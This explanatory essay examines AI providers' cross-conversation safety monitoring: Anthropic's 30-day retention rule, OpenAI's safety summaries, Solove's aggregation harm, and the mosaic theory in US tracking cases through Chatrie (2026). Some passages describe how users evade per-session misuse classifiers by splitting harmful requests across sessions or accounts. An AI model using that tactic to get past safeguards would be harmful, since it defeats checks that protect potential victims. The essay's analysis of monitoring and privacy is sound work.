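# When Safety Monitoring Across AI Conversations Becomes Surveillance

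## Conversation logs, safety checks and the idea of aggregation

Providers, the companies that run AI models and receive users' prompts, check how people use their chatbots. They look for fraud, hacking, weapons-making and the sexual abuse of children, and some also look for signs that a user may hurt themselves or someone else. Many of these checks cover one message or one conversation at a time. Others, called cross-conversation monitoring, compare several conversations from the same person or from accounts that seem to belong together.

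An AI provider can compare today's chat with one from three weeks ago only if it has kept the earlier chat or something derived from it, such as a summary or a score. A store of someone's conversations can reveal things that no single conversation does, which raises legal problems. Courts faced the same issue long before chatbots, in disputes over telegrams, police files and location records, and some came to accept that combining data can matter even when each piece is harmless. Any legal rule of that kind is an aggregation doctrine. The American version is the mosaic theory, under which a court judges many small acts of data gathering together. Whether such a rule applies to an AI provider depends first on who combines the data, because the law restrains governments and companies in different ways.

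### What a provider holds and how it checks it

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text goes to the provider's computers, where the model generates a reply and sends it back. The provider therefore has both sides of the exchange as it happens. What it keeps afterwards varies by product and contract, from nothing to a full history that the user can reread. The provider also has account records. In September 2025, US federal investigators obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to hand over a user's names, account credentials, session histories and IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection), according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

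Checking usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores a text for a category of harm. One common kind is the guard model, a language model that uses a written policy to label a text "safe" or "unsafe". *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that guard models are often tied to their makers' own list of harms, so they can miss types of misuse that the list omits. Conversations that a classifier marks for further review are called flagged content, and a stronger program or a staff member may review them.

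A safety classifier can detect more when it receives more text. It can detect a blunt request for ransomware from a single message, but it needs the whole conversation to detect a user who starts with chemistry homework and arrives at a nerve agent forty messages later. Neither check helps against someone who splits the job across several sessions so that each looks innocent. *Magnet* (2026) examines this tactic and attributes the failure to safeguards that start afresh with every session. The remedy is a monitor that "keeps state", meaning that it carries information from one session to the next. That information might be complete transcripts, a one-line summary or a number, which reveal very different amounts about the user.

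### Five chats in three weeks

Marta is a fictional chatbot user. On Monday she asks for the times of the Sunday bus to a city two hours away. On Thursday she asks whether her prescribed sleeping tablets will leave her groggy the next morning. The following Tuesday she asks how one of two joint tenants can get out of a lease. That Saturday she asks for help with a short letter to her employer that requests a transfer to another branch without giving a reason. The next Friday she asks whether a married parent may take a child to live in another town before a court has ruled on custody.

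People ask chatbots such things every day, and a classifier would rightly pass any one of these chats. Read together, they suggest that Marta is about to leave her husband and take their child. They also point to the day of the week and the destination. The person she most needs to hide this from probably lives in the same flat.

A program draws that conclusion, which Marta never typed, by comparing the five chats. The conclusion is then a separate piece of data, so the provider can keep it after deleting the chats, a reviewer can read it, and a court can order the provider to produce it. It may also be wrong. Marta may be asking for her sister, or her husband may be moving with her and the custody question may come from a television drama.

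Suppose a request from one account is for a polite letter in the style of a bank's customer service department. Requests from three other accounts are for the letter in German, a list of first names that were popular in the 1940s, and a web page with boxes for a username and a password. Eight more accounts are used to request small variations. Each request has many honest uses. But if all twelve accounts were opened on the same afternoon and the prompts are worded the same way, the most likely explanation is a scheme to trick pensioners out of their bank passwords, which can be detected only by comparing accounts.

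In late September 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompt structures to produce spam for search engines. No individual conversation broke the company's usage policy, but the pattern across them did. *Clio* (2024), the paper on the tool Anthropic used, reports that the company banned the network. Fraudsters and spammers have an obvious reason to split up their requests, so a provider that never compares conversations will miss a real class of abuse.

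The provider cannot run this check only on accounts involved in wrongdoing. A program has to process all the conversations to find that the twelve accounts belong together and that Marta's five chats are a private matter. The program's design can still change what it reports. In its general research use, Clio reports only broad patterns across many users. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* lists minimum group sizes and a bar on employees reading the raw conversations. A tool built that way might report that many people ask about custody without mentioning Marta. Anthropic also uses Clio for safety enforcement, which it acknowledges may require reviewing individual accounts. For that work, the company relies on strict limits on which staff can use the tool.

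### Aggregation as a separate harm

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argued that what happens to someone like Marta is a distinct privacy harm, which he called aggregation. Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* quotes the definition from his 2006 article of the same name: "the gathering together of information about a person". A single piece of information reveals little, but analyzing many pieces together can reveal facts that the person did not expect anyone to learn when she gave them away. In *Why Privacy Matters Even if You Have 'Nothing to Hide'*, Solove (2011) describes a shopper who buys a book about cancer and, separately, a wig. Either purchase could have many explanations, but together they suggest chemotherapy. Solove adds that the shopper might be willing to tell people about the illness, but would want to choose whether to do so.

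Solove sorts privacy problems into information collection, information processing, information dissemination, and invasions of people's private affairs. He classes surveillance as collection and aggregation as processing. The distinction matters for chatbots because a provider can aggregate without collecting anything new. Marta sent all five chats herself, so a rule that governs only collection would not cover the comparison three weeks later.

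Processing personal information also does damage that has little to do with being watched. Solove compares this harm to Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man faces a court whose file on him he cannot see or correct. Records leave things out, and the gaps lead to false conclusions. In one of Solove's examples, officials learn that someone has bought several books on making methamphetamine and suspect a drug lab, but the buyer is a novelist with a character who makes the drug. Chat logs contain more detail than purchase records, so a novelist's chats might well mention the novel, but a monitor that keeps only a score or a category would lose that detail.

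*"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy* (Solove, 2007) quotes Richard Posner, a federal judge who took the opposite view of automated sifting. Posner argued that machine processing "cannot, as such, invade privacy", since a computer is not a sentient being and its sifting keeps people from seeing most private data. This is a fair point about the bus timetable. If a program reads Marta's chats, finds no fraud and discards everything, it is hard to say what she has lost. The point weakens once the program's output has consequences, because a closed account or a call to the police does the same harm whether a person or a machine made the connection. Solove answers that as long as outsiders don't know what the analysis produces, they can't be confident that it leaves private matters alone.

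María Angel and Ryan Calo argued in 2024 that Solove's wider scheme has no clear test for what counts as a privacy problem, and that such a broad concept makes it easier for a sceptical court to dismiss a harm. Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, replies that narrow definitions have done more damage because they lead courts to miss problems that fall outside them. The comparison exposes Marta's plans whichever side is right about the word "privacy". The dispute matters more in court, where a judge who accepts that combining information matters still has to decide how much is too much.

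### Where "mosaic" comes from

American officials had been using the same idea for decades, mostly to keep their own information from the public. In 1972 Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, drafted a magazine article and outlined a book about the agency. The drafts named agents and gave details of operations still under way, according to the CIA's *The Marchetti Case, New Case Law*. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld an injunction against publishing classified material because Marchetti had signed a secrecy agreement. The judges also wrote that courts are badly placed to second-guess what counts as secret, because what "may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone who sees the whole scene.

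The image itself appears in the D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and other agencies for reading their international messages without warrants. Three telegraph companies had passed telegrams to the NSA. Its computers searched the traffic for words on watchlists, printed out the likely matches for analysts and discarded the rest unread. About 1,200 Americans were on the watchlists at one time or another. This system was a fairly close precursor of a classifier with human review, and Posner's argument would apply to it in full.

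The plaintiffs wanted to know whether the NSA had intercepted their messages. The court allowed the government to refuse to confirm or deny it. The judges reasoned that foreign governments might work out which circuits the agency monitored by comparing the plaintiffs who had been intercepted with those who had not. They described intelligence work as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to a cloak-and-dagger adventure. The plaintiffs, whom the government had watched, lost their case on this reasoning.

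The mosaic theory spread through disputes over the Freedom of Information Act, the 1966 law that lets the public request government records. Judge Williams of the D.C. Circuit later recounted that the FBI's director, William Webster, published an article on the theory in 1982 that described a bureau test called "Operation Mosaic". David Pozen (2005), in the *Yale Law Journal*, traced how the theory grew in these cases and became central after the attacks of September 2001. The lawyer Jameel Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, wrote that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that people usually invoke it as an argument for doing something, and they disagree about that argument.

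Specialists in official secrecy also disagreed about aggregation. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter that first appeared as an article in 1992, argues that a collection of unclassified facts should stay unclassified. If releasing each fact does no damage, it says, releasing all of them does none either, and an adversary could gather them anyway. If the collection does reveal a secret, one of the pieces should have been protected from the start. The chapter also relays a puzzle about whether a list of 23 missile silo locations, or of 499, should be secret when the location of one silo is public and the locations of all 500 are secret.

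That reasoning only partly applies to chatbots. No adversary can gather Marta's five chats independently, because only she and the provider have them, and protecting any one of them in advance would mean treating every question about a bus as sensitive. But the silo puzzle remains, because nobody can identify the chat that turns a harmless history into a revealing one. Any aggregation doctrine must either accept that or draw an arbitrary line.

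Courts also began to use the idea to protect individuals. In *Reporters Committee* (1989) the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a person's criminal record from journalists. Many of the entries were public somewhere, but the Court saw a vast difference between scattered courthouse files and one computerised summary. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, in *United States v. Maynard*, quoted the old line from the Marchetti case against the government. Emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* reproduces the passage. The argument that small facts add up, which officials use to protect their own secrets, can also apply to facts the police collect.

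### The legal terms

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. A search takes place when the government physically intrudes on a protected place to obtain information, or when it violates an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Officers normally need a warrant to search, which requires probable cause.

Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. It narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about phone location records that *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) revisits. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether the doctrine covers chatbot histories.

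The Fourth Amendment restricts only state action, meaning conduct that the law attributes to the government. A provider that reads its own logs for its own reasons therefore does not carry out a search under the amendment, however much it learns. If a private company becomes the government's agent, however, its conduct counts as state action. In *The AI Threat to Privacy*, Solove warns of a gap between these two cases, because agencies can buy or subpoena data that companies have already gathered.

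A retention period, the length of time an organisation keeps data before deleting it, limits how much anyone can compare. With a thirty-day period, all of Marta's chats are available at once, but with a seven-day period no more than two ever are, unless the provider has kept a summary of the others.

Purpose limitation, a rule central to European data protection law, means that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. It addresses the harm that Solove calls secondary use. For instance, a provider bound by the rule could not freely use its fraud-detection logs for advertising.

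### Surveillance in two senses

In ordinary speech, surveillance means watching people systematically, whoever does it. Solove uses the word similarly, for collecting information about people through watching, audio recording or data gathering. The computer scientist Roger Clarke coined "dataveillance" in 1988 for monitoring people through records about them. A provider that compares Marta's chats over three weeks fits both descriptions.

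American constitutional law has no general test for surveillance. A judge asks whether the government carried out a search, and a practice that most people would call surveillance may not count as one. Statutes, contracts and European law may still restrict it. The practice can also cause harm even if it isn't legally a search. Solove names two harms, deterring people from lawful activity and giving the watcher power over them, and a company can cause both. If Marta suspects that someone is piecing her questions together, she may never ask the one about custody.

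Five questions connect the legal and ordinary senses, and they apply whether the watcher is a police force or a chatbot company. The first is who watches, which decides whether the Fourth Amendment applies at all. The second is what the watcher combines: messages within one chat, one person's chats over weeks, or the chats of many accounts. The third is how long the watcher keeps the material, including summaries and scores as well as transcripts. The fourth is who can read it: a program, a handful of reviewers, or anyone with a subpoena. The fifth is where the results go. In Marta's case, the same inference could lead to a helpline number on her own screen or a report to the local police. If her husband were a police officer, only the helpline number would be safe.

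## Two systems that look across conversations: Anthropic's 30-day rule and ChatGPT's safety summaries

In May and June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly explained how they compare a user's conversations with one another. OpenAI announced on 14 May that a model writes short notes about some ChatGPT users' earlier chats, and that ChatGPT later takes these notes into account. On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping every prompt and output of its strongest models for 30 days, even for business customers who had arranged for it to store nothing. Anthropic keeps the full text and looks for patterns in it afterwards, while OpenAI looks for signs of danger first and records what it finds.

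### What Anthropic keeps, and why

Businesses often reach Claude through an API, which lets their own software send text to the model and receive its replies. Anthropic deletes most API text within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* Some customers, many of them in regulated industries, had a stricter arrangement called zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts or outputs after answering, with stated exceptions. The June rule withdrew ZDR for the most capable models, putting those customers on roughly the same terms as ordinary API customers.

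Anthropic calls the models under this rule "covered models". The first two were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model. Only approved partners can use Mythos, while Fable is on general sale with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six as of November 2026, after the company added new versions of both on 31 August and 9 November. Customers with ZDR can still use Anthropic's other models without storage, but the company keeps adding its newest and strongest models to the list.

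The rule also applies when a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, enforces it by blocking requests to Fable 5 unless the customer has turned on a setting that shares data with the model's provider.

The main reason Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives for the 30-day rule is that some misuse shows only when a program examines many requests together. At the launch, Anthropic also said that stored data would help it find and reduce false positives, the harmless requests that a classifier wrongly flags, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. This second reason deserves more attention than it got, because a reviewer who can see a novelist's other chats is more likely to clear a flagged question about drug-making than one who sees the question alone.

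Anthropic also promised not to train new models on the data or use it for any purpose unrelated to safety, according to a passage that a commenter quoted in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. The company set this limit on the data's use itself.

### Who may read it, and when it goes

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. Automated systems go through them, and only a small group of approved reviewers can open one, and only by a controlled route, for example after a classifier has flagged it. The system records each access in a log that reviewers cannot change or suppress. Eligible customers can also request their own audit logs and encryption keys that they manage.

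These controls guard against a curious or dishonest employee. They do much less to limit the automated comparison, which covers all stored traffic whether or not anyone opens a file.

Anthropic's wording has become looser since June. Under the first version of the rule, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, employees could open conversations only if a flag pointed to potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and reviewers used tools that prevented copying and downloading. The current text drops the word "serious", gives flagging only as an example of when a review can happen, and leaves out the sentence about copying. The exceptions to deletion have also loosened. In June, Anthropic said it would keep data beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation or the law required it. The current page replaces the investigation with a flag from the automated systems,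 which a classifier can raise without the human decision that opening an investigation presumably requires.

Anthropic may not have changed what its reviewers do, and *Covered Models* still has the older phrase about investigations. But a customer who wants to know when its data is deleted will find two answers on Anthropic's website. *Covered Models* also describes the 30 days as a minimum. For business customers in general, Anthropic may keep the text of flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

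### The customers object

Within a day, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms, Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge. The lawyers were worried about customer data and confidential information.

The security chiefs of two other companies, the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe, praised Anthropic on its launch-day support page, which another copy of the *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* thread reproduces. A commenter in lebovic's thread pointed out that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases", and took this to mean that Anthropic could hold data for as long as it liked. That goes too far, because Anthropic names its exceptions. The commenter also said that for a programmer using an AI agent, "all traffic" amounts to more or less the entire codebase. This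 is a good point, because thirty days of an agent's work can reveal far more about a business than thirty days of typed questions.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its 30-day rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but still called it essential. A company that expects to lose customers over a rule probably believes in the reason for it, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic wanted the data for training.

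The banks, law firms and health companies that objected mostly accepted that somebody should check for misuse, but they objected to a new outside company holding their records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* similarly concludes that customers objected to who would do the review rather than to being reviewed. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists what the arrangement would have involved for them: notifying all of their own customers, rewriting contracts, and meeting internal rules on how to store and audit sensitive material. Many of these firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and their own staff have clearance for this while Anthropic's reviewers do not.

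That article also notes that Anthropic says it must store data "for a meaningful period of time" but has not explained why that period should be 30 days. A patient attacker could wait longer, and a shorter window might be enough to catch most other attackers. Outsiders can't tell whether 30 days is too long or too short without figures on how many cases each extra week of storage uncovers. Anthropic already deleted ordinary API traffic after 30 days, so convenience may have influenced the choice.

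OpenAI also keeps API logs, which can include prompts, replies and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days by default, though approved customers can have their content left out under zero data retention. OpenAI may withdraw that exemption from a particular customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent activity that poses a severe risk. It may then keep and review the content that its classifiers flag. Most customers would prefer this narrower power to a rule for everyone, but it depends on suspecting someone first, so it would miss a pattern made up of requests that no classifier flags. Anthropic's rule is meant to catch those patterns, which requires the company to keep innocent traffic too.

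### The change of course in September

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets business customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. It reached public beta in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Until the system was ready for them, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

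For large regulated firms, this was nearly the reversal that *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes, less than three months after the rule began, but the default did not change. In November, *Covered Models* still set a 30-day minimum for every customer without an exemption. It limited the temporary exemption to a customer's own internal business applications, and Anthropic can modify or withdraw the exemption, for instance in response to misuse. A source had told Reuters in August that business customers would still have to keep their data for 30 days, but on their own cloud, which gave them a say over who holds the archive without removing it.

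The temporary exemption is awkward for Anthropic's original argument, because if 30 days of storage was essential in August, selected customers should still have needed it in September. The most likely explanation is that a known bank using Claude for its own work poses less risk than an unknown buyer, and the classifiers that check requests as they arrive still apply to both. That is sensible, but it means that storage was never equally necessary for all customers.

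### What the same companies keep about everyone else

The June rule did not affect people with personal Claude accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Providers generally keep private users' data far longer than the 30 days that the banks refused. The retention periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as they stood in autumn 2026.

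| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary saved chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After the user deletes it | Gone from company systems within 30 days | Gone within 30 days, unless the company has already de-identified it or has security or legal reasons to keep it | Chats that a human reviewer has seen stay for up to 3 years |
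| Chat used to improve the product | Up to 5 years in de-identified form, if the user allows training | De-identified copies are exempt from the 30-day deletion | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed it |
| Chat that raises a safety concern | Text up to 2 years and classifier scores up to 7 years, if flagged as a violation | Longer than 30 days where security or legal obligations require it | Up to 3 years after human review; some data longer to prevent fraud and abuse |

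These retention periods have exceptions. Anthropic reserves the right to keep any chat for as long as it needs to combat violations of its usage policy, and Google keeps some data longer for "legitimate business or legal purposes". Anthropic introduced the five-year period for Claude in a privacy policy change that took effect on 8 October 2025 and let the company train on consumer chats with the user's permission. The five-year period covers only chats that the user starts or resumes after turning on the training setting.

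Marta asked her five questions within nineteen days. If she asked them in ordinary chats, any of the three companies would still have all five at the end. Even if she deleted each chat the same evening, Anthropic and OpenAI might still have all five on their servers in the third week, since each company allows itself 30 days to erase deleted chats.

Using temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history, would help her with Google but not with OpenAI. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, which is long enough to cover all five questions. It does not use these chats to improve its models, but that would not prevent a safety comparison. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, so it would hold at most her first two questions at once, and only if she asked about the tablets earlier in the day on Thursday than she had asked about the bus on Monday. Google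 still uses these chats for protection, sometimes with human reviewers, but it could not piece together the story unless it had kept a chat for longer.

A bank with lawyers and a large budget got its records moved to its own servers, but private users have no comparable way to negotiate. Marta can only delete her chats or choose a different chatbot. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is for organisations, and OpenAI's similar system, Private Safety Processing, previewed in August, did not cover consumer ChatGPT plans either, according to Axios.

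Anthropic stores a bank's prompts under the June rule only to look for misuse, but it stores Marta's chats because she may want to reread them. Its safety checks also use those stored chats. A limit on safety retention would do little for her, since the chats would still be in her history.

### ChatGPT's safety summaries

In May, OpenAI addressed a different problem. A person may mention despair or anger at someone in one chat and ask an ordinary-looking question in another, and a model that sees only the second chat will answer without that context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the company's remedy, safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier context that matters for safety.

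A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the notes in rare, high-risk situations that involve suicide, self-harm or harm to other people. OpenAI stores each note for a limited time. If the user later raises something relevant to a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can use the note to answer more carefully. It may try to calm the situation, refuse to give harmful details or suggest something safer. OpenAI says it did not design the notes as a general memory or to personalise replies.

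Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when the model should write a note, how much of the earlier conversation matters, and how long ChatGPT should keep considering it. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds. Claude customers at least know that their period is 30 days, but ChatGPT users can't tell whether a note exists or when it will lapse.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations it had built to resemble dangerous situations, and counted how often the model gave the safe response OpenAI wanted. Within a single long conversation, safe responses rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, they rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases of harm to others.

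Only the second pair of results bears on the notes, because a model can look back over an open conversation without a summary. The gains are large for a change that stores so little, but they are hard to interpret because OpenAI left out the starting rates. An increase of 50% could take the model from 40 safe replies in a hundred to 60, or from 60 to 90, which would leave 40 bad replies in the first case and 10 in the second. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to use the earlier context more carefully, so the figures measure the combined effect of the notes and the training.

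The company scored the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy, the lower score, matters more for the person a note describes. An average of 4.34 could mean that nearly every note contains a small error or, if the lowest mark is 1, that five notes in six are perfect and the sixth is completely wrong.

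OpenAI also checked ordinary conversations and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with the summaries and replies without them. This shows that the feature does not spoil everyday chats, but not how often the model writes a note about someone who was never at risk, since that person might notice nothing. That rate is the most important missing number for a system that compares conversations.

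### A full archive and a short note

A leaked archive reveals more than a leaked safety summary. The archive contains everything Marta wrote about her bus times, her tablets and her lease, and anyone who gets hold of it can search it for things nobody had in mind when she wrote it. A safety summary leaves nearly all of that out, so someone who mainly fears a leak should prefer the summary.

But the summary already contains a conclusion, while the archive has none until somebody draws one. Suppose a program that watches for signs of suicide reads Marta's chats. It might record that she has asked about her sleeping tablets and wants to get out of her lease. Both statements are true, and a grader could rate the note fully accurate. Together they suggest that she is settling her affairs before she dies, when in fact she is planning to move to another city. OpenAI's description of the notes as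 "factual" does not address this problem, because a program can mislead just by choosing which facts to put together.

The mistake does little harm as long as the note only affects ChatGPT's replies. Marta would get a gentler answer and perhaps a helpline number she doesn't need. It would do more harm if staff or the police acted on the note. OpenAI's announcement covers only how the notes change ChatGPT's answers, not whether anyone at the company may read them.

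Notes are also easier to search than transcripts. Without notes, someone who wanted to find everyone in an archive who has thought about suicide would have to run a program over a vast number of conversations and decide what counts. With that work already done, the notes are close to a list of names, which an insurer or a hostile employer might want more than the transcripts.

ChatGPT keeps its safety summaries alongside regular chats, which stay in the user's account until the user deletes them. A reviewer who doubted a summary could therefore compare it with the original conversation. But OpenAI doesn't explain, in its announcement or on its retention page, whether deleting a chat also deletes the summary the model wrote about it. If the summary survives, the user has deleted the only evidence that could correct it.

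Anthropic's retention periods show the same weakness more clearly. A classifier score is also a derived record, and it contains even less information than a summary. The company may keep the score for up to seven years but deletes the flagged text after two. For up to five years, the score could therefore count against a user when nobody could check what the user had written.

OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety. In those fields a note would describe someone as a possible danger to others, but many people who ask alarming questions about viruses or software flaws do so for their work. A short note about a virologist might omit that they work in a laboratory, just as a score alone would omit that the novelist was writing a book.

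## From GPS tracking to Chatrie: when collected data becomes a search

Anthropic has not explained why it chose 30 days as the period for keeping prompts. American judges have had similar trouble choosing a number of days when deciding how long the police can track somebody before the tracking becomes a search. The shortest period of tracking that courts treated as a search fell from 28 days in 2010 to seven in 2018. In June 2026 the Supreme Court reduced it to two hours, for reasons that make it doubtful whether courts should count days or hours at all.

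### A beeper and one journey

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers in Minnesota hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a drum of chloroform that they expected a drug maker to buy. They followed the signal for a few hours to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because a driver on public roads shows his route to anyone who looks. The beeper only made it easier to learn what officers could have seen by following him.

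The defendant warned that the same reasoning would let the police watch any citizen around the clock. The justices replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply if that happened. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, they held that using a beeper to learn what was inside a private house was a search, so at that stage where the police tracked something mattered more than how long they tracked it.

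### Four weeks of GPS

In 2005 investigators attached a GPS device to a Jeep used by Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine, and recorded its movements for 28 days. They had a warrant, but it covered only the District of Columbia, and they attached the device in Maryland a day after the warrant expired. The case therefore depended on whether they had needed a warrant at all.

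In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that police had searched Jones by tracking his Jeep for a month. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that a stranger might notice the Jeep at one junction, but there was almost no chance that any stranger would see every trip for a month. Jones had therefore never exposed the whole month to the public. Ginsburg added that the whole month revealed more than the separate trips, using the government's own earlier argument that trivial facts can be revealing when combined. One visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but if she visits a baby shop a few weeks later, the two trips together suggest that she is pregnant.

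Chief Judge David Sentelle, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that a driver's expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and that any number of zeros adds up to zero. The gynaecologist example is a good answer, since facts about a person can reveal more together than they do separately. But Ginsburg could not say on which of the 28 days the tracking became a search.

The Supreme Court ruled for Jones in *United States v. Jones* (2012), mainly because the officers had trespassed on the Jeep by attaching the device. Five justices, in two separate opinions, would have found a search even without the trespass. Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, accepted short-term tracking but thought four weeks was "surely" too long for most offences. Sonia Sotomayor thought that even short-term tracking could reveal someone's family, politics, religion and sex life. Antonin Scalia,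 who wrote the majority opinion, asked Alito why four weeks was surely too long, and how he would treat tracking a dealer in stolen electronics for two days or a suspected terrorist for six months.

### Kerr's questions

Orin Kerr, a law professor now at Stanford, argued against the mosaic theory in a 2012 article in the *Michigan Law Review*. He wrote that judges had always considered each step of an investigation separately and asked whether that step was a search. Under the mosaic theory, they would have to judge a group of steps together, and nobody had said how to decide which steps to group.

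Scalia's question about length was only the most obvious difficulty with the mosaic theory. Suppose detectives track a car by GPS for five days, photograph it with number-plate cameras for another five and tail it in person for two. A court could count five days, ten or twelve. If the detectives stop for a month and start again, the count could continue or start over. Kerr also asked about remedies. If day 15 completes the mosaic, a judge has to decide whether to exclude only the later evidence or also what officers gathered on day one, when they had broken no rule. Kerr advised courts to drop the theory and let legislatures regulate long-term tracking.

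Alito's partial answer in *Jones* was that an officer who is unsure can always get a warrant. That helps a detective planning a month of tracking, but not a judge who must decide, years later, whether an officer without a warrant broke the law. David Gray and Danielle Citron, two law professors who replied to Kerr in 2013, proposed asking whether a technology makes broad and indiscriminate surveillance possible, however the police used it in the case at hand. Courts would then not have to count days of tracking, but they would treat ten minutes of GPS tracking like ten weeks.

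Courts also pick somewhat arbitrary numbers when they need to. The Supreme Court normally gives the police 48 hours to get a judge's finding of probable cause after they arrest someone without a warrant, though the Constitution doesn't mention 48 hours. A number of days for tracking would be no more arbitrary, if the Court were willing to choose one.

### Seven days of phone records

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court partly chose one. Police investigating a string of robberies of Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores had used court orders, which require less than probable cause, to get the phone location records of a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, from his wireless carriers. A phone creates such a record whenever it connects to a cell tower. The records located Carpenter an average of 101 times a day, each time to within a sector of between an eighth of a square mile and four square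 miles. One carrier handed over records covering 127 days.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a five-justice majority, held that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". He built on the *Jones* concurrences, and through them the idea behind *Maynard* became law. But Roberts also relied on features of phone records that have little to do with combining many days of movements. A phone, unlike a car, goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. The carriers' records covered everybody, including people not yet suspected of anything. They also showed past movements, so the police did not have to decide in advance whom to follow, as they do with a GPS device.

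Roberts limited the holding to seven days or more and left shorter periods open. The seven-day figure came from the period requested in an order to the other carrier, which produced only two days of records. In dissent, Justice Anthony Kennedy called the six-day cutoff arbitrary.

### Nineteen phones in Midlothian

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned much less data. On 20 May 2019 an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to report which phones were inside a boundary drawn on a map at a given time.

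The warrant was addressed to Google, whose Location History feature logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. More than 500 million people had switched the feature on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, and by 2020 it was receiving more than 11,000 a year. Google had worked out a three-step procedure with law enforcement, and the Midlothian police followed it.

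| | Phones | Period | Area | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step one | 19 | One hour, from 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | Within 150 metres of the credit union | No |
| Step two | 9 | Two hours, from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | Anywhere the phones went | No |
| Step three | 3 | No further location data | | Yes, with contact details |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential part of town right after it.

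Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a concurrence that the officers had first asked for the later data on all 19 people, and that nothing in the warrant stopped them. They accepted data on only nine partly because Google insisted. Even those nine included people whose phones showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

The lower courts disagreed on these questions. The trial judge thought the warrant was plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence that officers gathered in reasonable reliance on a warrant. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, found that no search had taken place. The full court then split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

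### No free hours

The Supreme Court ruled six to three on 29 June 2026 that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. The government mainly argued that two hours of location data reveals too little to count as a search, which amounted to asking for a grace period of some number of hours.

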